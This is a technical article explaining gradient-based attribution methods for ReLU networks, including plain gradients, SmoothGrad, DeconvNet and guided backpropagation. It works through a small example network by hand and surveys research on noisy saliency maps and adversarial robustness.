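# Gradient-based attribution through ReLU layers: masked backward passes and the plain gradient

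## ReLU networks, backpropagation and attribution maps

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a neural network's output by scoring the features of its input. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the scores form an attribution map, an array the size of the input that shows how each feature contributes to one chosen output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) describes the usual display as a heatmap in which red marks features that raise the chosen output and blue marks features that suppress it.

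The simplest such map is the plain gradient, the exact derivative of the output with respect to each input feature. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a class score. Other methods of the same period, including DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, change one step of the gradient calculation so that only positive signal passes back through the network's rectified linear units (ReLUs). The resulting maps look much cleaner than the plain gradient, but researchers disagree about how to interpret them.

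Attribution maps are hard to evaluate partly because there is no correct map to compare them with. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that an input with d features has d unknown scores and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many maps fit. Removing a feature and measuring the drop in output is also an imperfect test, because the removal itself introduces noise. Many researchers therefore require maps to satisfy certain axioms, such as completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and its value at some reference input. Wang and colleagues add that a map can satisfy the axioms and still not be useful.

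### Units, gates and logits

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called its bias. The total is the unit's pre-activation, z. A ReLU then outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights and biases, and they stay fixed while an attribution method runs.

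The top layer has no ReLU. In a classifier, it outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of the exponentials.

ReLU(z) equals z multiplied by a gate that is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) bases its analysis of ReLU networks on this identity. The weights are the same for every input, but the gates depend on the input, so each input has its own active sub-network. A layer's gates, listed in order, form its forward mask.

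Let Wₖ be the matrix of layer k's weights, with one row per unit, and let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with the forward mask on its diagonal. Multiplying by Dₖ keeps the active units and sets the rest to zero. A layer without biases turns its input a into DₖWₖa. Convolutional layers, which are standard in image networks, are also matrix multiplications once the pixels are in a suitable order, so the same algebra applies to them.

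### The example network

The example network has two inputs, three ReLU units in its first hidden layer (h), two in its second (g), two logits (A and B) and no biases. The table shows its computation for the input (2, 1).

| Unit | Formula | Pre-activation | Output | Forward mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| h₂ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
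| g₁ | ReLU(h₁ − h₂ + h₃) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| g₂ | ReLU(h₂ + h₃) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit A | 2g₁ − g₂ | | 3 | no ReLU |
| Logit B | −g₁ + 3g₂ | | 1 | no ReLU |

So h = (3, 1, 0) and g = (2, 1), and class A scores higher, 3 to 1. Of the five units, only h₃ is inactive.

### Backpropagation

The derivative of a logit with respect to an input feature is the rate at which the logit changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a network, the feature affects the logit through many intermediate units. The chain rule gives the combined rate by multiplying the rates along each chain of units and adding the results across chains. For example, if v changes three times as fast as u, and w changes twice as fast as v, then w changes six times as fast as u.

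Backpropagation applies this rule from the output downwards. It starts with the weights that connect the chosen logit to the top hidden layer. At each layer it passes a vector, the backward signal, through two steps. The first step is the ReLU: an active unit has derivative 1 and lets the signal through, and an inactive unit has derivative 0 and blocks it. (At z = 0 exactly the derivative does not exist, and the usual convention is to block.) The second step sends the signal down the connections to the layer below, which amounts to multiplying by Wₖᵀ, the transpose of the weight matrix, whose rows are the columns of Wₖ. For a network with two hidden layers and output weights w the whole calculation is

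gradient = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ w,

read from right to left. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the gradient as a matrix product of this kind for any number of layers. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives the equivalent step-by-step form: if eₖ is the signal that arrives at layer k, then eₖ₋₁ = WₖᵀDₖeₖ.

For logit A in the example network, the backward signal starts as (2, −1), the weights of g₁ and g₂ in the formula for A. Both units are active, so the signal passes through them unchanged. The unit h₁ feeds only g₁, with weight 1, and receives 2. The unit h₂ feeds g₁ with weight −1 and g₂ with weight 1, so it receives 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3. The unit h₃ feeds both with weight 1 and receives 2 − 1 = 1. The forward mask of the h layer is (1, 1, 0), which turns (2, −3, 1) into (2, −3, 0). The input x₁ has weight 1 in both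 active h units, so it receives 2 − 3 = −1. The input x₂ has weight 1 in h₁ and −1 in h₂, so it receives 2 + 3 = 5, and the gradient of A is (−1, 5).

For logit B, the signal starts as (−1, 3). The h units receive −1, 1 + 3 = 4 and −1 + 3 = 2, and the mask zeroes the third value, leaving (−1, 4, 0). The inputs receive −1 + 4 = 3 and −1 − 4 = −5, so the gradient of B is (3, −5).

The calculation treats the gates as constants, although they depend on the input. This is valid because a small enough change in the input flips no gate, unless some pre-activation is exactly zero. In the example network, the gates keep the pattern in the table for every input with x₁ > x₂ > 0. In that region, the formulas reduce to A = −x₁ + 5x₂ and B = 3x₁ − 5x₂, and the gradients consist of their coefficients. For example, raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 lowers A from 3 to 2.9, which matches the coefficient of −1.

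Simonyan and colleagues motivate the gradient map in a similar way. In a linear model, the size of a feature's weight shows how much the feature matters, and near a given image the gradient supplies the weights of a linear approximation to the network. For a ReLU network, this approximation is exact only within the region. At the input (1, 2), on the other side of the line x₁ = x₂, h₂ is off and h₃ is on, so the gradient of A is (1, 3) and its x₁ component has changed sign.

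The two gradients also help explain why attribution methods usually work on logits. At the input (2, 1), softmax gives class A a probability p of about 0.88. With two classes, the gradient of that probability is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two logits' gradients, here about 0.105 × (−4, 10), or (−0.42, 1.05). This map mixes evidence for A with evidence against B. Simonyan and colleagues saw the same effect when they generated images to maximise a class. The optimiser could raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores, so they used the raw score to keep the image specific to the chosen class. Another problem is that the factor p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) notes that researchers had recognised this fading of gradients in high-certainty decisions as early as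 the first visual explanations, which explained probabilities.

### The gradient as a sum over paths

Multiplying out the matrix product also lets us write the gradient as a sum over paths. A path starts at an input feature, goes through one unit in each hidden layer, and ends at the logit. It is active if every hidden unit on it is active. The derivative of the logit with respect to a feature is the sum, over all active paths from that feature, of the product of the weights along each path. Lakshminarayanan and Singh decompose the output itself in the same way, as a sum over active paths of the path's input value times the product of its weights.

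For logit A, the example network has three active routes from the output down to the h layer (the route through g₂ to h₁ is inactive because the weight from h₁ to g₂ is zero). Each active route continues to both inputs.

| Route down from A | Product so far | Full path to x₁ | Full path to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁, then h₁ | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| g₁, then h₂ | 2 × (−1) = −2 | (−2) × 1 = −2 | (−2) × (−1) = 2 |
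| g₂, then h₂ | (−1) × 1 = −1 | (−1) × 1 = −1 | (−1) × (−1) = 1 |
| Total of positive paths | | 2 | 5 |
| Total of negative paths, without the sign | | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient | | −1 | 5 |

The positive paths total (2, 5) and the negative paths total (3, 0). The gradient is their difference, (−1, 5). For logit B, the positive paths total (4, 0) and the negative paths total (1, 5), so the gradient is (3, −5). *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proves that every ReLU network allows a split of this kind.

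The score of x₁ for logit A is small because the paths between them largely cancel: their weights total 5 in absolute value but sum to −1. A deep network has far more paths that can cancel. In a fully connected network whose hidden layers all have the same width, the number of paths to each logit is the number of inputs times the width raised to the number of hidden layers. A network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units has 7.84 million paths to each logit. Backpropagation computes their sum without listing the paths, because it adds up the signal at each unit before passing it on.

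This addition at each unit also means that the sign of the backward signal at an intermediate unit can differ from the sign of a complete path through it. The signal that reaches h₂ for logit A is −3. The weight from x₂ to h₂ is also negative, so both paths from x₂ through h₂ are positive, and they contribute 3 of x₂'s 5 units of positive weight. A method that discards the negative signal at h₂ therefore loses this positive evidence about x₂ along with the negative evidence about x₁, so keeping only positive signals at each ReLU is not the same as keeping only positive paths.

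### Gradient times input, and biases

The gradient measures the effect of changing a feature, not how large the feature currently is. Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by its current value. For logit A the map is (−1 × 2, 5 × 1) = (−2, 5), and for logit B it is (3 × 2, −5 × 1) = (6, −5). The scores in each map sum to the logit, which is 3 for A and 1 for B.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, state the general result that, for a ReLU network without biases, the output equals the sum over features of gradient times input. Within a region, such a network is a linear function with no constant term, like −x₁ + 5x₂ above, so multiplying its coefficients by the inputs and adding the products gives the output. Gradient times input therefore satisfies the completeness axiom for these networks. It is also related to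 layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and distributes it among the units of each lower layer in turn. Shrikumar and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, showed that the basic form of this method reduces to gradient times input when the activations are piecewise linear, biases are included in the calculation and a small stabilising constant is taken to zero.

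Biases break the sum. Suppose g₂ had a bias of 1, so that g₂ = ReLU(h₂ + h₃ + 1). On the input (2, 1) it would output 2 in place of 1, logit A would fall from 3 to 2, and logit B would rise from 1 to 4. The network would now choose B. Yet no gate has flipped, so both gradients are exactly what they were, and gradient times input still sums to 3 for A and 1 for B. The missing amounts, −1 and 3, are the bias times the derivative of each logit with respect to that bias. Srinivas and Fleuret's formula for the general case adds just these terms:

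output = sum of (input × its gradient) + sum of (bias × its gradient).

In the path picture described in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024), every bias starts its own paths, which run from the biased unit to the output. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked the identity numerically and found a discrepancy of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. The network must be in evaluation mode for this check, because dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, would give each pass a different mask.

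A bias can affect the gradient only by opening or closing a gate. Adding a bias of 2 to h₃ in the original example network raises its pre-activation from −1 to 1, which opens the third gate and changes the gradient of A from (−1, 5) to (−2, 6). Otherwise, the bias terms only add a constant to the logit, and *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) shows that this constant stays the same until the input enters another linear region. For the same reason, a penalty on the gradient of a ReLU readout sends no training signal to the biases, according to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*.

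How much a map loses by leaving out the biases depends on the network. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which the bias part of a network alone classified more than 30% of test images correctly on CIFAR-100, where guessing among the 100 classes would get about 1%. Hesse and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, removed the biases from image classifiers and lost only a little top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Apparently, a network can rely heavily on its biases even when it could do nearly as well without them. Without biases, however, an all-zero input always gives an all-zero output, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge may be a problem in some settings.

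### The two masks

Everything so far has used only the forward mask, which depends on the input but not on the choice of logit. In the example network, it is (1, 1, 0) at h and (1, 1) at g for both A and B. The backward mask has a 1 for each unit that receives a positive backward signal and a 0 for every other unit, so it does depend on the logit. At g, the backward signal is (2, −1) for A and (−1, 3) for B, so the backward mask is (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B.

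Simonyan and colleagues compared DeconvNet with backpropagation layer by layer and found the two equivalent at convolutional and max-pooling layers. They differ only at the ReLU, where backpropagation masks the backward signal by the sign of the unit's pre-activation and DeconvNet masks it by the sign of the backward signal itself.

Each of the two masks can be applied or not, which gives four rules for a ReLU layer. The table applies each rule to the same signal, the (2, −3, 1) that reaches h in the plain gradient calculation for logit A. At h, the forward mask is (1, 1, 0) and the backward mask is (1, 0, 1). In a full backward pass, each rule also acts at g, so the signal that reaches h can differ between rules.

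| Masks in use | What a unit with pre-activation z does with signal s | (2, −3, 1) becomes | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | passes s | (2, −3, 1) | none; this is the gradient of the linear network that remains without the ReLUs |
| Forward only | passes s if z > 0 | (2, −3, 0) | plain gradient |
| Backward only | passes s if s > 0 | (2, 0, 1) | DeconvNet rule |
| Both | passes s if z > 0 and s > 0 | (2, 0, 0) | guided backpropagation |

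## The plain gradient on a deep network

### The 2013 saliency maps

We can check the plain gradient of the example network by hand. Simonyan and colleagues computed the same quantity for a convolutional network with 1,000 classes, which they had trained on the 1.2 million photographs of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. For each test photograph, they ran one backward pass from the logit of the top class, which gave a derivative for each colour value in the image, or three per pixel.

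To get one score per pixel, they took the largest absolute value among the three derivatives. They averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph, which probably removed some of the noise that later researchers complained about. They called the result a saliency map, a name that many later papers use for the plain gradient itself.

Taking absolute values discards information about the class. The example network's gradients for logits A and B, (−1, 5) and (3, −5), point in nearly opposite directions, but if x₁ and x₂ were two colour channels of one pixel, that pixel would score 5 for both classes. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that whether to keep the sign depends on the data. The handwritten digits in MNIST are always white, so a positive derivative is evidence for the class and its sign is worth keeping. On ImageNet, absolute values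 gave clearer pictures, possibly because an object can be lighter or darker than its background. The paper also had to cap scores at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels could otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

The maps tend to highlight the region that contains the object, but Smilkov and colleagues describe the match as rough at best, with many bright pixels that look randomly chosen. Simonyan and colleagues could still use the maps to locate objects. They built a colour model of the object from the top 5% of pixels in each map and a model of the background from the bottom 30%. A segmentation algorithm then used the two models to outline the object. In the ImageNet localisation challenge, this method had a top-5 error of 46.4%, although the network was trained without object positions. The winning entry, which used positions in training, had an error of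 29.9%.

### Cancellation and switching units

One source of noise is cancellation between positive and negative paths, which already makes the score of x₁ for logit A small in the example network. In a deep network, the positive and negative totals can both become very large while their difference stays small.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to show how fast this happens. The model assumes that each layer has N units, half of them active, and that the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 2/N, a common way to initialise ReLU networks. Across L layers there are about (N/2)ᴸ active paths, and the product of the weights along each has variance (2/N)ᴸ. The products are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to (N/2)ᴸ × (2/N)ᴸ = 1. The gradient therefore has the same typical size at every depth.

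For Gaussian weights, the absolute values of the path products have an expected total of (N/π) to the power L/2, which grows by a factor of about 8 per layer when N is 200. After ten layers, they add up to about a billion, but the gradient is still around 1. These figures do not carry over to a trained network, because training makes the weights depend on one another, but they do show why a small change in the set of active paths can change the gradient completely.

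Such changes happen whenever a unit switches on or off, because every path through that unit appears or disappears at once. The logit remains continuous. The example network's gradient for A changes from (−1, 5) to (1, 3) at the line x₁ = x₂, but the logit formulas for the two sides agree on that line. At (1.5, 1.5), for example, both −x₁ + 5x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂ equal 6.

Smilkov and colleagues looked for these jumps in an image classifier. They moved from a photograph to a slightly noisy copy in small steps and recorded the derivatives with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values. The two images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image in between correctly, but the derivatives changed substantially, even relative to the largest derivative in each map. Depth makes such jumps more common, since the number of linear regions in a ReLU network can grow exponentially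 with depth but only polynomially with width.

### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi and colleagues studied this effect in networks with random weights, one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. If all the units were linear, the derivative would be the same everywhere.

With one hidden layer, the plot of the derivative looks like a random walk. As the input rises, units switch on one at a time and each adds its weight to the derivative, so the derivatives at neighbouring inputs share most of their terms. With 24 layers, the plot looks like white noise, and the derivative at one input is almost uncorrelated with the derivative at the next. "The Shattered Gradients Problem" calls this the shattering of the gradient.

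This follows from the path model, in which two inputs have correlated gradients only to the extent that they share active paths. If half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both, the inputs share (N/4)ᴸ paths. Multiplying by the variance of each path's product of weights gives (N/4)ᴸ × (2/N)ᴸ = (1/2)ᴸ, so the correlation halves with every layer.

Skip connections slow this decay. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the gradient has a path around the layer for every input. In the simplest version, each layer multiplies the gradient's variance by 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance between the gradients at two inputs by 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. The correlation is therefore multiplied by 3/4 at each layer.

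| Layers | Correlation without skip connections, (1/2)ᴸ | Correlation with skip connections, (3/4)ᴸ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

Networks used in practice usually have higher correlations than those in the last column. They include batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's pre-activations to a standard mean and variance, and some also multiply each layer's contribution by a small factor β before adding it to the skip connection. With both, the correlation decays roughly as 1/(β√L). For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 when β is 0.1 and 0.1 when β is 1.

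They measured the same pattern in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They compared the gradients for batches of 256 images with random Gaussian vectors. As depth increased, the gradients came to resemble the random vectors much faster in networks without skip connections.

These results come from untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. The results also depend on the assumption about shared units, which held on average in their networks with batch normalisation. Without batch normalisation, the share of jointly active units rose with depth. Shattering concerns how the gradient changes from one input to another, so it differs from visual noise in a map, where neighbouring pixels of the same image get unrelated scores.

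### Saturation

The gradient can also miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then saturates, staying at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The gradient therefore violates an axiom called sensitivity, which requires a feature to get a non-zero score when an input and a reference input differ only in that feature and give different outputs.

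A ReLU that is off can cause the same problem. In an example from *Not Just a Black Box*, a unit outputs 2 at the reference input and is off at the input to be explained. Both input features then have a gradient of 0, even though the drop from 2 to 0 is informative. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* adds that saturation can make a map focus on irrelevant features. This makes sense for a displayed map, because weak derivatives stand out when the features that matter most have derivatives near zero.

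In these examples the derivative correctly shows that a small change to the feature would have no effect. Methods designed for saturation measure a different quantity, usually by comparing the input with a reference. Integrated gradients, for instance, averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that gradient times input is the one-step version of this method with an all-zero reference.

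### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad is a response to the fluctuation of the gradient between similar inputs. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input n times, computes the plain gradient each time, and averages the results:

SmoothGrad map at x = (1/n) × sum of the gradients at x + noise₁, …, x + noiseₙ.

In the example network, the input (1.6, 1.5) is close to the line x₁ = x₂, and the plain gradient of A there is (−1, 5). If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 76% of the samples stay on the same side of the line and 24% cross to the side where the gradient is (1, 3). The average gradient tends to 0.76 × (−1, 5) + 0.24 × (1, 3) = (−0.52, 4.52). For the mirrored input (1.5, 1.6), the average tends to (0.52, 3.48). The plain gradients of these two inputs differ by 2 in each component, while the smoothed gradients differ by about 1.

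Smilkov and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. If the fluctuations in the samples are uncorrelated, averaging 50 samples reduces them by a factor of √50, or about 7. Judging only by eye, they found the averaged maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients in a random sample of 200 images. Training the network on noisy images also made its maps cleaner, and combining the two methods gave the best results.

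Researchers disagree about what the average represents. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as the exact gradient of a smoothed function, whose value at each point is the network's average output over noisy copies of the input. More noise makes the map more stable but less specific to the original input. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputes that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient, and describes it as approximately the plain gradient plus a series of higher-order derivatives. This description suits smooth networks better than ReLU networks. Inside a linear region, the higher derivatives are all zero, so the series would give (−1, 5) in the example above, but the average is (−0.52, 4.52).

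### Evidence that the noise is real

SmoothGrad's success does not settle whether the noise is meaningful. Smilkov and colleagues considered whether the scattered pixels are central to the network's decision or the raw gradient is a poor measure of importance. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls the question uncertain.

Some of the best evidence for the first possibility comes from adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the loss, the error measure that training minimises, and trains the network on the changed image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained networks this way on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, then plotted the gradient of the loss with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling. The gradients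 followed edges and other visible features of the image, whereas those of networks with standard training showed no coherent pattern.

If the gradient formula alone produced the noise, changing the training should not remove it. Tsipras and colleagues explain the difference with a simple classification problem. One feature matches the label 95% of the time, and many others are each only weakly related to the label. A classifier that averages the weak features can be more than 99% accurate. Its gradient is zero for the strong feature and spread evenly over the weak ones, which correctly reflects how it works. An adversary can defeat it by shifting every weak feature slightly, so a robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature. A scattered map could likewise accurately reflect a network that combines many weak features, although Tsipras and colleagues describe their work on gradients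 as exploratory.

In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann and colleagues tried to measure the effect. They defined robustness as the distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. They compared this with alignment, which they defined as the input's length times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the input and the map. The two quantities are equal for a two-class linear model without a bias.

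The distance to the nearest tie and the alignment are also equal in the example network at (2, 1), if the map is the gradient of A − B. Logit A exceeds logit B by 2, and the gradient of the difference is (−4, 10), which has a length of about 10.8. The nearest tie is therefore 2/10.8 ≈ 0.19 away. The alignment is |2 × (−4) + 1 × 10| / 10.8, which is also about 0.19. This network could be more robust at that input only if its map aligned better with the input.

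Etmann and colleagues made networks more robust by penalising large loss gradients during training, so their results do not depend on adversarial examples. On both MNIST and ImageNet, networks with higher median robustness had higher median alignment, though the effect levelled off on MNIST. Within a single network, robustness and alignment were strongly correlated across MNIST images, but there was no visible correlation across ImageNet images. Etmann and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater non-linearity of ImageNet models. The relationship therefore holds for networks on average and does not show whether the map of a particular photograph is reliable. They also warn against treating alignment as a measure of interpretability. Pixels in a black region of an MNIST image are zero, so they add nothing to the product of map and input, even if the absence of a stroke there is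 important evidence.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) found a trade-off on CIFAR-10 between test accuracy and the interpretability of gradients. However, *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that training against very small changes to the input gives structured gradients and accuracy comparable to that of standard networks, though not much robustness. A cleaner map may therefore require only a little robustness.

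Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) suggest a mechanism for this sparsity in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. Within a linear region, an adversary that can change each feature by at most ε can lower a logit by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. For logit A at (2, 1), that sum is 1 + 5 = 6, so changes of 0.1 can lower the logit by 0.6. Adversarial training therefore works much like a penalty on this sum, which tends to push many of the derivatives to zero. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite data, infinite width and vanishing ε. Their proof uses a training objective that matches adversarial training exactly only for certain loss functions. The mechanism explains why the maps become sparse, but a sparse map could still highlight features that mean nothing to a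 person.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, connect the jumps between inputs to the noise within a map. They argue that for data like images, where neighbouring pixels mostly have similar values, sharp changes in the network's function show up as fine-grained variation across the pixels of its gradient. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how much the ReLU's corner at zero was rounded off. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, more rounding gave smoother plain gradients on average.

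On this account, the noise is part of the function the network has learned, and smoothing the map afterwards hides that noise. Mehrpanah and colleagues use the term "explanation gap" for the difference in fine detail between the original and smoothed maps. A network trained with rounded ReLUs can have a smooth map without this gap, but it is a different network, so its map cannot explain the original network's decisions.

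### Sensitivity and relevance

A gradient can describe the function correctly and still be a poor explanation. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), Kim, Seo and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a patch of random pixels that carried no information about the class. A network trained on these images was about as accurate as one trained on the originals, but its saliency maps were non-zero inside the patch. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps can be misleading, and suggest that noise arises when irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs in the forward pass.

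A non-zero derivative in the patch means that changing those pixels changes the logit, so the word "untruthful" is too strong if the question is what the network responds to. Training need not have removed this response completely, as long as it was too weak to cause many errors. The experiment does show that not every bright pixel carries evidence about the class, but Kim and colleagues caution that it does not show all noise to be irrelevant.

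Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, question whether the gradient is the right object to explain. In a linear model, the weights show the pattern the model responds to. They argue that a ReLU network's hard gates undermine this interpretation, because a unit just below zero contributes nothing to the map even if it belongs to the same pattern as its active neighbours. They therefore soften the gates only in the backward pass, which leaves the network's output unchanged, and report better scores than the gradient in most of their comparisons. However, the resulting map is no longer the derivative of the network's function. Mehrpanah and colleagues raise the same concern about methods that discard negative gradient values. They group these methods with SmoothGrad as ways of explaining a smoother substitute for the network.

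## DeconvNet: keeping positive signal without the forward mask

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced DeconvNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to see which pattern in a photograph had made a particular hidden unit of an image classifier respond. The name comes from the deconvolutional network, which Zeiler and other colleagues had earlier used to learn features from unlabelled images. The 2013 paper does not train DeconvNet and uses it only to probe a network that is already trained.

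### The backward procedure

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces a feature map, an array of its responses at every position. A ReLU then sets the negative responses to zero. In some layers, max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small region of the map.

DeconvNet runs these operations in reverse. After an ordinary forward pass, the user chooses one activation and sets all the others in its layer to zero. Three steps then repeat, layer by layer, until the signal reaches the pixels:

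1. Unpooling puts each value back where the maximum of its region was and fills the rest of the region with zeros. The forward pass has to record these positions, which Zeiler and Fergus call switches. If a region held 1, 4, 0 and 2, a backward value of 5 returns to the place of the 4.
2. Rectification sets negative values to zero.
3. Filtering applies the transposed filters, which means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally.

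The procedure starts from the unit's activation, while backpropagation starts from 1. This difference only multiplies the whole map by a positive constant.

Zeiler and Fergus rectify the backward signal because the feature maps in the forward pass are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative. They treat the signal as an estimate of each layer's activity, whereas in backpropagation it is a derivative, which can be negative. The estimate can be poor. Starting from g₁, whose activation is 2 in the example network, the procedure reconstructs the h layer as (2, 0, 2). The real activations were (3, 1, 0), so the reconstruction assigns activity to the one unit that was off.

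In a footnote to the 2014 conference version of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus say they also tried the forward mask at this step and got much less clear pictures. So they chose their rule at least partly for how the pictures looked.

### What the projections revealed

Zeiler and Fergus applied the method to an eight-layer network trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet 2012. They modelled the network on AlexNet, with which Krizhevsky and colleagues had set the record on that benchmark. For each feature map, they took the nine strongest activations across the validation images and projected each one separately back to the pixels.

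Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with feature maps for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 responded to whole objects in different poses. For one feature map in layer 5, the projections highlighted the grass in the background of all nine image patches, which otherwise seemed to have little in common.

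The method also helped to find a fault in AlexNet. Projections from the second layer contained aliasing, false patterns that arise when a signal is sampled too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus traced the aliasing to the first layer, whose filters moved across the image four pixels at a time. Those filters also covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the step from four pixels to two. Top-5 error on the validation images fell from 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%.

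This is good evidence that the projections can help engineers improve a network, but weaker evidence that each projection correctly shows what a unit responded to. To check that, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across an image and recorded the activity of the layer 5 feature map that had responded most strongly to the image. Activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection. However, they illustrate this with only three images, and the test mainly checks whether the projection is in the right place.

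The same three images show why a projection from one unit does not explain a classification. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge a general shortcoming of the method, which is that it shows one activation at a time rather than the joint activity of a layer.

### The comparison with backpropagation

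Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet and the plain gradient differ only at ReLU layers, and the chain rule explains why. For a convolution, the gradient passes back through the flipped filter, as the signal does in DeconvNet. For max pooling, the output has derivative 1 with respect to the largest input and 0 with respect to the others, so the gradient returns to the same position that DeconvNet records.

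| Step | Plain gradient | DeconvNet |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | flipped filter | flipped filter |
| Max pooling | signal goes to the position of the maximum | signal goes to the position of the maximum |
| ReLU with pre-activation z and backward signal s | s if z > 0, otherwise 0 | s if s > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Whole map, two hidden layers without pooling | W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ w | W₁ᵀ ReLU(W₂ᵀ ReLU(w)) |

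Simonyan and colleagues concluded that gradient methods generalise DeconvNet, because backpropagation can start from a unit in any layer, including a class score. Zeiler and Fergus had projected only from convolutional layers. Later researchers also applied the DeconvNet rule starting from logits, which makes it an attribution method.

AlexNet contains one more type of layer, which normalises each response by the responses around it. Unlike backpropagation, DeconvNet skips this layer in the backward pass, but this has little effect on the maps.

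### DeconvNet on the example network

For logit A, the signal at the g layer is (2, −1), and the DeconvNet rule changes it to (2, 0). The h units then receive 2, −2 and 2, and rectification leaves (2, 0, 2). Input x₁ receives 2 − 2 = 0 and x₂ receives 2 + 2 = 4, so the map is (0, 4).

This is close to the gradient, (−1, 5), but partly by coincidence. In the gradient, x₁ scores low because of the negative signal at h₂, which is active. DeconvNet discards that signal and gets a similar result from the positive signal at h₃, whose input weights are the negatives of h₂'s. But h₃ is inactive, so it contributed nothing to the logit.

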